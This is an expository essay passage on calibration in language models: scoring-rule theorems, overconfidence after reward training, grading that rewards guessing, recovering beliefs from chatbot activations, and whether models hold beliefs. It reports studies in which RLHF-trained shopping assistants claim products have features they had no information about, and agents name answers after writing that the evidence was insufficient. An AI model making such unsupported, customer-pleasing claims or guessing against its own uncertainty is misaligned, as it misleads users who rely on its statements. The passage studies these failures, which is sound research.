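A rule that treats 70% and 71% completely differently would be hard for a neural network to carry out. The main theorem therefore allows only gradual rules, in which the size of the correction changes no faster than the forecast itself. Let $\mathrm{pGap}(f)$ be the most that a gradual rule can take off the expected squared error of a model $f$. Błasiok and colleagues compare it with the smooth calibration error, a relative of ECE that needs no bins:

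$$\mathrm{smCE}(f) = \sup_{\eta}\ \mathbb{E}\bigl[(y - f(x))\,\eta(f(x))\bigr],$$

where $\eta$ ranges over gradual functions with values between −1 and 1. It is large if the model's errors follow a pattern that somebody could predict from its forecasts alone. The theorem is

$$\mathrm{smCE}(f)^2 \;\le\; \mathrm{pGap}(f) \;\le\; 2\,\mathrm{smCE}(f).$$

The left-hand inequality is the one that matters here, and its proof takes a line. Suppose some $\eta$ achieves a correlation of $c$ with the errors. Shift every forecast by $c\,\eta$, and the expected squared error becomes

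$$\mathbb{E}[(y-f)^2] - 2c^2 + c^2\,\mathbb{E}[\eta^2] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}[(y-f)^2] - c^2.$$

So if a pattern has strength $c$, a gradual rule can always reduce the loss by at least $c^2$. If no gradual rule can reduce the loss by more than 0.01, the smooth calibration error is at most 0.1. A similar pair of bounds holds for log loss, with the corrections applied to the log odds.

It is less certain that this theorem carries over to real networks. A gradual correction to a single number takes only a few extra layers, so a deep network trained until no easy improvements remain should already have made it. Logistic regression has no extra layers with which to make the correction. Błasiok and colleagues proved a version of this for an idealised procedure that minimises squared error plus a penalty of $\lambda$ per unit of complexity. If a correction adds at most one unit, the smooth calibration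 error of the result is at most $\sqrt{\lambda}$. They only conjecture that ordinary gradient descent behaves like this procedure, and they call the conjecture "informal and speculative".

The argument also concerns the loss on new data, which training lowers only indirectly. A network that has memorised a small training set has almost no training loss but can still be very overconfident about new examples. An earlier generation of image classifiers had this problem. Large language models train on so much text that their loss is nearly the same on training data and new data, which may be why they are better calibrated.

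### From tokens to meanings

Log loss scores a language model on individual tokens rather than on the answers users care about. A model asked for the capital of France might write "Paris", "It's Paris" or "The capital of France is Paris", so no single token's probability is its confidence in Paris. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) asked whether training on tokens also calibrates a model's confidence in its answers, however they are worded.

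They use a function $B$ that sorts every possible response into a class, so that all the Paris answers count as one. If the model gives the string $z$ the probability $p_\theta(z \mid x)$ after question $x$, its probability for class $k$ is

$$\pi_x(k) = \sum_{z\,:\,B_x(z) = k} p_\theta(z \mid x).$$

The largest of these is the model's semantic confidence. The model is semantically calibrated if, among the questions where its semantic confidence is 70%, its leading answer is right 70% of the time.

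Suppose the leading answer is right only 60% of the time on those questions. The model could multiply the probability of every string in the leading class by 0.64 and rescale. This would lower the class's probability from 70% to 60% and reduce the model's log loss by about 0.023 per question. Nakkiran and colleagues proved that for any model, grouping and set of questions, the model is calibrated over the groups exactly when no adjustment of this kind lowers its log loss.

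A language model can't easily make the adjustment, however, because it writes one token at a time. To make Paris answers less likely overall, it has to shift the probability of its first word by an amount that depends on how likely it is to end up answering Paris. It therefore needs an estimate of its own answer distribution before it writes anything, but it doesn't need information about which answer is correct. Nakkiran and colleagues also proved that if a model has such an estimate at every point in its response, a small circuit on top of the model can compute the adjusted token probabilities.

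Nakkiran and colleagues did not prove that training finds this circuit. Their argument assumes that pretraining makes every easily learned improvement, as Błasiok and colleagues conjectured, and that an adjustment that is easy to represent is also easy to learn. The test questions also have to resemble the training text, so they would not be surprised by poor calibration on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. Their overall claim, which they present as a heuristic, is that a base model will be semantically calibrated on questions where it can easily predict its own answers in advance.

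### Testing the prediction

The heuristic implies that base models should be calibrated when they answer directly. It gives no reason to expect calibration after post-training with human feedback, DPO or verified reward, though it doesn't rule it out. It also gives no reason to expect calibration when a model reasons step by step, because on a hard problem the model can't predict what answer its reasoning will reach.

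Nakkiran and colleagues ran more than 650 evaluations of openly available Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama models with between 0.5 and 70 billion parameters. They tested both base models and instruct models, which developers have post-trained to follow instructions. The questions came from two mathematics sets, one at grade-school level and one mostly at competition level, and two factual sets, TriviaQA and SimpleQA. They prompted the models to answer with a word or short phrase, in a full sentence or, for mathematics only, after a chain of thought, which is written reasoning. They drew 50 responses to each question, grouped them by meaning and compared the largest group's share of the responses with its accuracy.

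| Model | Short answer or sentence | Chain of thought (mathematics) |
|---|---|---|
| Base | Nearly always well calibrated | Underconfident |
| Instruct | Often overconfident | Underconfident on grade-school problems, overconfident on harder ones |

Base models that answered directly were well calibrated whatever their size, including those with under a billion parameters, and accuracy had no visible relation to calibration error. This fits the view well, since a small model that knows little can be as well calibrated as a large one if both were trained with the same loss. The results for Mistral-7B also fit. It was well calibrated as a base model and reasonably so after supervised fine-tuning, which still uses log loss, but its calibration became much worse after further training with DPO. The data changed along with the objective at each stage, so this comparison is only suggestive. DPO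 is also not reinforcement learning in the strict sense. Nakkiran and colleagues named reinforcement learning as the cause of the damage in their earlier abstract, but in the abstract of their 2026 conference version they attribute it to instruction tuning in general.

The chain-of-thought results are hard to explain if calibration depends only on the loss function. A base model that was calibrated on mathematics problems when it answered immediately became miscalibrated when it reasoned first. The model had the same weights, trained with the same loss, in both cases, and only the form of its answer differed.

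The errors were also unusual because the model was underconfident. Suppose 30 of 50 chains of thought reach the answer 42 and the other 20 scatter over different mistakes. The semantic confidence in 42 is 60%. On the grade-school problems the leading answer was almost always right, so 60% was much too low. Raising the share of chains that end at the leading answer would lower the loss, as the theorem requires. But to make that adjustment, the model would have to predict the leading answer before it starts reasoning, and it uses a chain of thought because it doesn't yet have that answer.

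Nakkiran and colleagues tested this explanation. They trained a small add-on to each of five Qwen2.5 base models to predict immediately which answer the model would eventually give, for all three styles of response. Where the add-on predicted the model's answers well, the model tended to be well calibrated. The predictions were worst for chains of thought and for the smallest model's full sentences, which also had high calibration error.

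A proper loss calibrates the answers that a model can predict in advance. This matters more than it did a few years ago, because leading models now usually reason before they answer.

### One question under two objectives

The overconfidence of the instruct models has a simpler source. Consider a kind of question on which everything the model knows supports answer A with probability 0.7 and answer B with probability 0.3, and let $q$ be the probability that the model says A. If the model predicts text in which the right answer follows the question, its expected log loss is

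$$-0.7 \ln q - 0.3 \ln(1-q),$$

which is lowest at $q = 0.7$. If the model instead earns 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, its expected reward is

$$0.7q + 0.3(1-q) = 0.3 + 0.4q.$$

This is a straight line, and it is highest at $q = 1$.

| Probability of saying A | Expected log loss (lower is better) | Expected reward (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 70% | 0.61 | 0.58 |
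| 90% | 0.76 | 0.66 |
| 99% | 1.39 | 0.70 |
| 100% | Infinite | 0.70 |

Expected log loss grows without limit as the probability moves from 70% to 100%, while expected reward keeps rising. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) calls the general phenomenon distribution collapse. A language model that purely maximises reward puts all its probability on the best-scoring response, or on several if they tie. Better exploration or a perfect reward function wouldn't prevent this, because the collapsed model is the optimum.

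Developers usually add a penalty for leaving the starting model. Let $\beta$ be its weight (the $\tau$ in the formula for RLHF), and let the starting model say A 70% of the time. Training now maximises

$$0.3 + 0.4q - \beta\left[q \ln\frac{q}{0.7} + (1-q)\ln\frac{1-q}{0.3}\right].$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives the odds of saying A:

$$\frac{q}{1-q} = \frac{0.7}{0.3}\, e^{0.4/\beta}.$$

At $\beta = 1$ the model says A about 78% of the time, and at $\beta = 0.1$ more than 99%. Only an infinitely heavy penalty would keep it at 70%, and then it would learn nothing from the reward. Korbak and colleagues give the general solution for a response $y$ to a prompt $x$:

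$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(y,x)/\beta}.$$

*Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) points out that the same formula covers human feedback and verified answers, since the two differ only in where the reward $r$ comes from.

Korbak and colleagues read this formula as Bayes' rule, with the starting model as the prior and the exponentiated reward as the evidence. This analogy can mislead when applied to calibration. In the example, the starting probability of 70% already contains everything the model knows about which answer is right. The average reward of 0.7 for A reflects the same knowledge, so combining the two counts the same evidence twice. The resulting 78% is how often the model will answer A, not a better estimate of the chance that A is right.

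Rewards can also encourage calibration. The agent that was offered varying sure payments had the same incentive as a forecaster under a proper scoring rule, and developers can also build a proper score into the reward. Someone who holds that calibration comes from the loss can therefore accept that some rewards produce it. A plain reward for correct answers doesn't provide this incentive.

### Saying and believing

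The derivation does not imply that a model that always answers A believes A is certain. A person who is 70% sure of A and has to name one answer should name A every time, since naming B three times out of ten would make the answers worse. Base models do vary their answers in this way, because they are trained to reproduce a distribution. The probability that a base model says "A" can therefore serve as its probability that A is right, as long as the text it learned from usually gives right answers. After training on reward, the probability of saying "A" is a policy, and it can reach 100% while the probability of A being right stays at 70%.

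OpenAI's results for GPT-4 illustrate the difficulty. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reprints plots that compare the probabilities GPT-4 assigned to the options A, B, C and D with how often each was correct. The base model was well calibrated, and the model after reinforcement learning was not. The plots show token probabilities, not what the model writes when someone asks how sure it is. A model with well-calibrated beliefs would also look miscalibrated on such a plot if it had learned always to give its best answer, so the plots are not enough to support some readers' conclusion that human feedback had taught GPT-4 to lie.

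The measurements of Nakkiran and colleagues have the same limit. If a model answers A in all 50 samples and is right on 70% of such questions, their method records a confidence of 100% and a calibration error of 0.30, whatever the network's internal probability may be. Their experiments are good evidence that post-training breaks the calibration of a model's outputs, but they don't show whether a better-calibrated probability remains inside the network. Even if one does, an observer can no longer read the model's uncertainty from how often it gives each answer.

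### Grading that rewards guessing

A base model's habit of speaking in proportion to its beliefs has a cost. Say it has no idea of someone's birthday and spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates. It is calibrated, but whenever it continues the sentence "She was born on", it names a date and is almost always wrong. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* turns this into a theorem. Let $\mathcal{V}$ be the set of valid texts and $\mathcal{E}$ the set of plausible but false ones. Then the share of false texts among those the model writes satisfies

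$$\mathrm{err} \;\ge\; 2\,\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}} - \frac{|\mathcal{V}|}{|\mathcal{E}|} - \delta.$$

Here $\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}}$ is how often the model's probabilities would misclassify texts from an even mixture of valid and false ones. The term $\delta$ measures miscalibration at a single threshold, and Kalai and colleagues show that log loss pushes it towards zero, by the familiar argument that a simple rescaling of the model's probabilities lowers the loss whenever $\delta$ isn't zero. When $\delta$ is small, a model that can't tell true birthdays from false ones has to write false ones.

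A base model's error rate on arbitrary facts that follow no pattern should be at least roughly the share of those facts that appear exactly once in its training text. If 20% of birthdays appear exactly once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the training text contains no errors. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) had established a narrower form of this result that did not include prompts or the option of abstaining.

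A model avoids these falsehoods by saying "I don't know", and one that does so reliably has a large $\delta$. A trustworthy assistant should therefore be miscalibrated, in this technical sense, as a predictor of text. Its users need a probability that determines when it makes a claim and how firmly.

Common grading practice discourages models from admitting ignorance, because a wrong answer scores no lower than a blank and a guess may be right. Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for admitting ignorance and the tenth gave a little. Although benchmarks are not training objectives, developers use benchmark scores to choose data, algorithms and finished models. Rewarding models for verified answers brings the same incentive directly into training.

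To fix this, they propose that the instructions in each question state a confidence threshold for answering and the matching penalty for a mistake. The two are related by the same rule as in the experiment by Wang and colleagues. For example, a threshold of 75% goes with a penalty of 3, and a threshold of 90% with a penalty of 9. The rule only determines whether to answer, so a model could follow it perfectly at one threshold without being calibrated at others, which is a reason to vary the threshold.

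Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) tried this in a later version of the work, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. They tested four leading models of late 2025 on the 4,326 factual questions of SimpleQA: Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. They also tested a simple safeguard, in which a model answers twice and abstains if its two answers disagree. Under ordinary grading, the safeguard lowered Gemini's accuracy from 71% to 61%, although its score would have risen from 0.43 to 0.52 with a one-point penalty for each mistake. Once the questions stated the scoring rule, the safeguard improved every model's score at every penalty. With no penalty, the models used their second attempt to pick the better answer.

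Without the safeguard, the four models declined more questions as the stated penalty rose, unlike the models that Wang and colleagues tested, but the four still declined far too few. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero, so they would have done better by answering "I don't know" to every question.

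## The view that later training changes what a model says, not what it believes

On this view, a language model forms its beliefs while it learns to predict text, and later training mostly changes how it reports or acts on them. A chatbot that always gives its best answer may still hold the probability it assigned to that answer before it learned to respond this way. Rewarding a model for pleasing raters may encourage it to sound surer about the capital of France, but doesn't encourage it to forget what the capital is.

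If later training changes what a model says but not what it believes, experimenters should be able to recover good calibration from a chatbot by correcting its outputs or by reading its internal states. They should also find cases where a model's claims and actions contradict beliefs that they can measure separately.

### One temperature for every question

Early evidence came from a side experiment by Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*. They were mainly studying base models, but they also tested a chatbot trained with human feedback to be helpful and harmless. Its probabilities looked very miscalibrated. They then adjusted the temperature $T$, which turns each probability $p_k$ into

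$$p_k' \propto p_k^{1/T}.$$

A temperature above 1 makes the probabilities less extreme. A single setting of 2.5, the same for every test, removed most of the miscalibration.

A single number used to rescale all of a model's probabilities can't contain information about individual questions. If it repairs the model's calibration, the probabilities must already have separated the questions the model was likely to get right from the others, but on a stretched scale.

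The earlier example of a penalised reward for correct answers shows how such stretching can arise. Suppose that a calibrated starting model gives answer A the probability $p$. After training with a penalty of weight $\beta$ for drifting from the starting model, the log odds of saying A are

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} + \frac{2p-1}{\beta}.$$

The added term grows roughly in proportion to the original log odds, so dividing their sum by a single temperature nearly cancels the term's effect. The table uses $\beta = 1/3$, for which a temperature of 2.5 works well.

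| Starting probability of A | After training on reward | After a temperature of 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 73% | 60% |
| 70% | 89% | 69% |
| 80% | 96% | 78% |
| 90% | 99% | 86% |

Without the penalty, every figure in the middle column would be 100%, and changing the temperature could not restore the differences between questions. Kadavath and colleagues similarly warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might distort calibration too much for a temperature change to correct.

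Later work found other limits. Xie, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Calibrating Language Models with Adaptive Temperature Scaling*, noted that human feedback distorts calibration by varying amounts. They fitted a separate temperature for each token, which improved calibration by 10–50% over earlier methods. Temperature also has little effect on how confidently a model words its claims. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), models used phrases that strengthen a claim more often than phrases that weaken it, even at the maximum temperature, perhaps because raters reward confident wording.

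*Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) proposed ways of getting models trained on human feedback to state calibrated confidence in words, as an alternative to using their token probabilities. *BaseCal* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) later tested one of its prompts on three small chatbots and five sets of questions. Stated confidence had a lower expected calibration error (ECE) than the chatbots' token probabilities in 13 of the 15 combinations. It was still far from calibrated, with an average ECE of 0.29, compared with 0.37 for token probabilities.

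### Reading a chatbot through its base model

Tan and colleagues had a more direct way to look for the old calibration. Their chatbots were versions of Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5 and Olmo 2 with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and the base model of each is openly available. In one method, the base model rereads the chatbot's answer $y$ to question $x$, and the confidence is the average probability it gives to the answer's $n$ tokens:

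$$c(x,y) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} P_{\text{base}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

In the other method, Tan and colleagues fed the same questions and answers to both models, recorded the activations in their final layers, and fitted a linear map, $h_{\text{base}} \approx W h_{\text{chat}} + b$, from the chatbot's activations to the base model's. To get a confidence, they pass the chatbot's activations through the map and then through the base model's output layer, so they don't have to run the whole base model at the time of the answer. Neither method requires knowing which answers are correct.

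| Source of confidence | Average ECE, all 15 combinations | Llama 3.1 on TriviaQA | Llama 3.1 on Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot's token probabilities | 0.370 | 0.173 | 0.453 |
| Chatbot's stated confidence | 0.287 | 0.177 | 0.269 |
| Base model rereading the answer | 0.164 | 0.031 | 0.246 |
| Linear map from the chatbot's activations | 0.186 | 0.039 | 0.249 |

Rereading had the lower error, but the linear map is better evidence for the view. When the base model rereads an answer, the confidence comes from a different network, so it could be well calibrated even if the chatbot had lost all the relevant information. The map uses only the chatbot's activations, and its error was almost as low. It also worked about equally well on sets of questions it had not been fitted to. Tan and colleagues conclude that post-training does not entirely destroy the information needed for calibration.

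Some of the improvement may come from the wording of the answers. The average covers every token, including those that affect only style, and a base model may assign low probability to a chatbot's phrasing whether or not the answer is true. Lower confidence, whatever the reason, improves the ECE of an overconfident model. On Natural Questions, the ECE was still about 0.25.

Brier scores reflect resolution as well as calibration. On TriviaQA, the base model's confidence in Llama's answers scored 0.172, and the chatbot's own probabilities scored 0.170 after Tan and colleagues used the correct answers to fit a temperature. The chatbot's outputs had therefore lost almost no information except their scale. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of 57 subjects, fitting a temperature only improved the chatbot's score to 0.202, while the base model scored 0.147. The linear map scored 0.150, so the information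 missing from the chatbot's outputs was still in its activations.

However, a map can extract information that the chatbot itself no longer uses, and people disagree about whether such information counts as a belief.

Olmo 2 has public checkpoints from each stage of post-training, so Tan and colleagues could see when the overconfidence appeared. On TriviaQA, the ECE of its token probabilities was 0.163 after imitation, 0.196 after DPO and 0.212 after RLVR. Most of the final error was present before the model was trained on preferences or rewards. This is some evidence against the view that calibration comes from the loss, because imitation still uses log loss, though on a much narrower kind of text. The linear map reduced the error to between 0.027 and 0.058 at all three stages.

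### When the answer comes from reasoning

Tan and colleagues tested factual questions and left complex reasoning for later work. In *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs*, Zollo, Wang and Zemel (2026) had base models score the answers of five Qwen3 reasoning models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. The questions covered mathematics, science and trivia.

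| Source of confidence | AUROC across the five models |
|---|---|
| Base model, scoring the answer alone | 0.46–0.51 |
| Base model, scoring the reasoning and the answer | 0.34–0.43 |
| Agreement among 100 answers from the reasoning model | 0.81–0.85 |

Scores below 0.5 mean that the base models tended to give higher probabilities to wrong responses than to right ones. Agreement among a reasoning model's own responses separated right from wrong well, so the reasoning models had a useful signal of confidence. However, they had not simply inherited it from the base models.

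Results on grade-school mathematics suggest why. The reasoning models got 91% of these problems right. The base models, given only the question and the final answer, had a calibration error of 0.81 on a variant of ECE that averages the squared gaps between confidence and accuracy. With accuracy that high, an error that large must come from underconfidence. A base model that hasn't done the calculation has little basis for giving 42 a higher probability than 43. When the base models were also given the reasoning, their score was an average over a long text, most of which has little bearing on whether the final answer is right. Zollo and colleagues add that such reasoning may be unlike anything the base models were trained on.

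The view needs amending for models that reason. They may learn facts and arithmetic by predicting text, but their confidence in a particular answer can form while they work on it. If later training teaches a model to reason better, it changes what the model believes by the time it answers.

### Repairing calibration with more training

In *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025) reduced overconfidence in four chatbots by training them further. Developers had trained three with DPO and one, Vicuna, with RLHF. The researchers measured confidence as the probability each model gave to the letters A to D on multiple-choice questions. They blame the overconfidence on "preference collapse", in which a model learns to favour the preferred answer more strongly than the raters did. In their account, this tendency carries over to multiple-choice questions,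 where the model favours one letter whether or not it is correct.

The lighter of their two repairs fine-tuned each chatbot on 3,000 questions, using log loss on the correct letter. The heavier repair also trained the chatbot to predict the text of the questions and added an explicit penalty for miscalibration. They tested the repaired chatbots on 2,000 other questions from the same sources.

| Chatbot | ECE before | ECE, temperature only | ECE, lighter repair | ECE, heavier repair | Accuracy: before, lighter, heavier |
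|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 Tulu | 0.195 | 0.113 | 0.024 | 0.090 | 62%, 64%, 83% |
| Vicuna | 0.142 | 0.060 | 0.038 | 0.047 | 43%, 45%, 60% |
| Olmo 2 | 0.156 | 0.067 | 0.054 | 0.099 | 62%, 66%, 85% |
| Mistral | 0.201 | 0.080 | 0.065 | 0.098 | 63%, 65%, 83% |

The lighter repair cut the ECE from 14–20% to about 2–7%. Accuracy rose by only one to four percentage points, so the training mostly changed how much probability the chatbots gave to answers they could already choose between. This is weaker evidence than it seems that the models' earlier beliefs survived later training, because the repair used correct answers and a proper scoring rule, and so would also be expected to work if calibration comes from the loss. The temperature results are stronger evidence, because changing the temperature can't teach a model anything about the questions and still removed between 42% and 60%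 of the error.

The heavier repair made the chatbots much more accurate and left them less calibrated than the lighter one did. Xiao and colleagues explain this with a threshold, the highest accuracy a model can reach while perfectly calibrated:

$$a^* = \max_\theta\ \mathrm{ACC}(\pi_\theta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathrm{ECE}(\pi_\theta) = 0.$$

A model below $a^*$ can become calibrated without losing accuracy, and preference-trained chatbots usually seem to be in this range. Above that point, a model must by definition lose accuracy to become perfectly calibrated. Without the penalty for miscalibration, the heavier training produced a model with about 90% accuracy and poor calibration. With the penalty alone, the model guessed at random, so it was almost perfectly calibrated, with 25% accuracy.

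Xiao and colleagues leave open where the threshold lies for a given network. The threshold isn't a general law of forecasting, since a model that was always right and always certain would have an expected calibration error (ECE) of zero. The gain in accuracy was also narrow. On Arc-Challenge, a science test not used in the training, the heavier repair did no better than the lighter one for three chatbots and only negligibly better for Olmo 2. Still, the result limits the view, because enough fine-tuning changes which answers a model gives and how reliable they are, and correcting how the model reports its confidence is then not enough alone to restore its calibration.

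### Claims that ignore the model's beliefs

Testing whether a model asserts things it doesn't believe requires measuring the belief and the claim separately. *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) uses the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's definition of bullshit as speech produced without regard for truth. In the experiment, a language model acts as a shopping assistant with private information about three products, and a customer asks for a particular feature. The information may show that the cheapest product has the feature, show that it doesn't, or leave this unknown. A second language model then classifies what the assistant claims.

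Before RLHF, an assistant built on Llama-3-8b claimed that the product had the feature in 21% of cases where this was unknown and 12% of cases where the product lacked it. After training for immediate customer satisfaction, these rates were 85% and 68%. In one example with a related model, a customer insisted on an OLED television, and the assistant had no information about the panels in two of the sets. Before RLHF it said so, but afterwards it suggested that those two sets could offer deeper blacks and more vibrant colours.

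To measure belief, Liang and colleagues put the same matter to the model as a multiple-choice question and read the probability $p$ of the first token. They then calculated a "Bullshit Index" from the correlation $r$ between $p$ and the claim $y$, which is 1 if the model asserts the statement and 0 if it denies it:

$$\mathrm{BI} = 1 - |r(p,y)|.$$

An index of 0 means that a model's claims either match its beliefs exactly or reverse them exactly, as a consistent liar's would. An index of 1 means that its claims and beliefs are unrelated. Suppose a model gives half of a set of statements a 90% chance of being true and the other half a 10% chance. If it asserts only the likely ones, its index is 0. If it then starts to assert half of the unlikely ones too, the index rises to 0.42, although its beliefs haven't changed.

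After RLHF, the index rose by 0.285, and the models made more claims, especially where their measured belief was low. Liang and colleagues conclude that the models had become "uncommitted to reporting" the truth, more than confused about it.

The index alone can't establish that later training changes what a model says and not what it believes. It would also rise if the claims stayed the same and the measured beliefs became noisier, and RLHF can distort the token probabilities used to measure belief. The false claims are easier to interpret because the assistant had the facts in its instructions. For the same reason, they test whether a model reports what it has just read, and are weaker evidence about beliefs formed during prediction training.

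### Answering while the question is open

Actions can go against beliefs too. Sin, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs*, studied agents that have to decide when they have enough evidence to answer. In one game, a red cylinder is under one of four cups. On each turn the agent writes a "belief line" listing the answers still possible, then lifts a cup or names its answer. Its instructions were to answer only once the evidence identified the answer. If it has lifted cups 1 and 3 without finding the cylinder, the line should read "Possible: cups 2, 4" and the agent should lift another cup.

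The simulator has the rules of the game, so it can calculate the agent's correct belief state at every turn. The observations in these games contain no noise, so each one either rules out a possibility or is consistent with it. Sin and colleagues call the evidence sufficient once the leading answer has a probability of at least 95%.

Sin and colleagues tested three vision-language models that had already been through post-training, using three benchmarks. HiddenGames contains the kinds of game that they also used for training. In Pro-Worlds, the agent sees a large picture through a small moving window. RoboQuest consists of tasks in simulated kitchens, where there is no exact belief state, so they checked instead whether the agent had gathered everything the task required.

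Before the new training, the agents often wrote that several answers were possible and then chose one anyway. Across the nine combinations of model and benchmark, they did this on 3% to 68% of turns where the evidence was insufficient and their belief line was undecided.

Sin and colleagues then trained the agents with a reward based on the exact belief state. A "teacher" program plans ahead from this state, and the reward for an action is the log of the probability that the teacher would take it. With two cups left, the reward is about 0 for lifting one of them and −7.42 for naming cup 4, even if the cylinder is under cup 4. An ordinary reward for correct answers would give that lucky guess full credit. The belief line does not affect the reward, but each update changes the probability of the whole turn, including that line.

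After this training, the agents answered on only 0.1% to 2.2% of such turns, and their accuracy rose by 17 percentage points on average. Training on correct final answers alone lowered average accuracy by 1 or 5 points, depending on the algorithm.

The belief lines did not improve in the same way. The table shows the share of turns, before and after training, on which the belief line named exactly the answers the evidence allowed.

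| Benchmark | Qwen3.5-4B | Qwen3-VL-4B | Qwen3-VL-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| HiddenGames | 47.8% → 60.3% | 46.8% → 41.0% | 48.4% → 45.5% |
| Pro-Worlds | 82.4% → 75.0% | 77.1% → 69.3% | 75.7% → 70.8% |
| RoboQuest | 83.8% → 84.2% | 72.0% → 77.9% | 73.7% → 85.9% |

The experiment separates belief from action unusually well, because the agent writes both in the same turn and the experimenters know what the evidence supports. The agent often answered early just after writing that it didn't have enough evidence, so an early answer did not show that it thought the evidence was sufficient. Training could therefore change how the agent acted on an open question without making it consistently better at recognizing which questions were open.

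Experiments that rewarded the belief lines support the same conclusion. When Sin and colleagues added a reward for accurate lines, two of the three models wrote exact lines more often on HiddenGames, but accuracy did not rise for any of the three. When they trained one model only on the accuracy of its lines, it played no better than before on HiddenGames, and its success on RoboQuest fell from 34% to 20%.

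The separation is incomplete. Trained agents keep going longer, so more of their lines describe complicated situations that untrained agents never reach. In situations that both reached while several answers were still possible, the trained agents more often wrote exact lines and less often settled on one answer too early in them. For the games with cups and other objects on a table, Sin and colleagues attribute 53% to 83% of the drop in early answers to agents acting on their lines, and the rest to more cautious lines.

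Acting on a belief also helps only when the belief is right. In the tabletop games, when a trained agent answered with sufficient evidence and its line named one answer, that answer was correct 70% of the time. In most of its wrong answers with sufficient evidence, the line had already excluded the correct answer.

It is unclear how well the lines match anything inside the networks. A line is a list without probabilities, so an agent that favoured cup 4 at 90% might still write "cups 2, 4" and then sensibly guess. The experiment also measured what the agents wrote and did, not their activations. Since each update trained the line and the action together, an agent may have learned to write a line that suits its next move rather than to choose a move that follows from its belief. The models had also already been through post-training, so the experiment can't show whether the beliefs on those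 lines came from learning to predict text.

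## The view that models have no beliefs apart from how they are questioned

On the sceptical view, there may be nothing inside a network for an agent's written statements of belief to match. Asking what a model believes would then be like asking how far away Paris is without saying from where. The question of whether two training objectives produce the same beliefs would have no answer unless it specified how the models are questioned.

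### Probes that read something else

One argument for this view starts from the failures of probes:

1. If a model believes a statement, its activations should record that it takes the statement to be true, and a probe should be able to find the record.
2. A probe that had found it would give opposite verdicts on a statement and its negation.
3. Probes that do well on ordinary statements fail to do this.
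4. So those probes read something else, and their success is no evidence of belief.

The third premise comes from *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, by the philosophers Levinstein and Herrmann (2023). They ran short statements through LLaMA 30b, a model from Meta, and trained probes on labelled statements about animals, cities, companies and other topics. A probe on the final layer was right 82.6% of the time on scientific facts it had not seen, but only 40.8% of the time on negated facts such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", which is worse than chance. Training on the original facts and on 550 negated statements about companies raised accuracy on the negated facts only to 52.6%. A probe that ignored the word "not" would have scored about 17%, so it is unclear what the probe was detecting.

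Levinstein and Herrmann also tested contrast-consistent search, a method that needs no labels. It looks for a function $p$ of the activations that makes the following loss small for each statement $x^+$ and its negation $x^-$:

$$\bigl(1 - p(x^+) - p(x^-)\bigr)^2 + \min\{p(x^+),\, p(x^-)\}^2.$$

The first term penalizes the two probabilities for not adding up to one, and the second discourages an answer of 50% to everything. The probes reached a very low loss but were right only 50–57% of the time, where 50% is the minimum possible. The final-layer probe had learned to detect "not", with an average output of 0.968 for statements without a negation and 0.035 for statements with one. Stricter consistency checks wouldn't fully solve this, because many properties besides truth pass them. For example, the probability that a sentence is both true and commonly believed and the probability that it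 isn't also add up to one.

The conclusion in step 4 is about particular probes and is far from showing that models have no beliefs. Levinstein and Herrmann reject that inference. Like defenders of the view that demanding goals force accurate beliefs, they think a network trained only to predict words may need to keep track of what is true. In their view, whether it does so is largely an empirical question.

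Later work has also weakened the third premise. *Truth is Universal*, a response to the negation failure, reports a classifier that separates simple true and false statements with 94% accuracy. Marks and Tegmark had found that the direction in activation space that separates true from false can differ between affirmative and negated statements about the same cities, which probably explains the earlier failure. A probe fitted to affirmative statements could then fail on negated ones even if the network had the information needed to classify them.

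### Beliefs that belong to a character

A second argument would stand even if probes worked perfectly. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) starts from the premise that a base model learns to continue text as its training data would. The people and characters in that data hold many conflicting beliefs. The model therefore continues a prompt best by producing what the speaker in it would say, and any belief expressed is that speaker's. A different prompt brings a different speaker with different beliefs. Shanahan and colleagues conclude that "it is role-play all the way down", since nothing in the training requires the network to hold a view of its own behind those of the speakers.

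Proponents of this view illustrate it with the game of twenty questions. A chatbot says it has thought of an object, answers yes-or-no questions about it, and then names it. If the user regenerates that last reply, the chatbot will sometimes name a different object that fits the same answers, because it had never settled on one.

Responsiveness to evidence could work the same way. A detective in a novel who finds a fingerprint becomes surer of the suspect's guilt, while a conspiracy theorist becomes surer that somebody planted it. A good text predictor has to predict both reactions. Asking whether the model itself updates correctly would then be a mistake, because the updating would belong to the characters it portrays.

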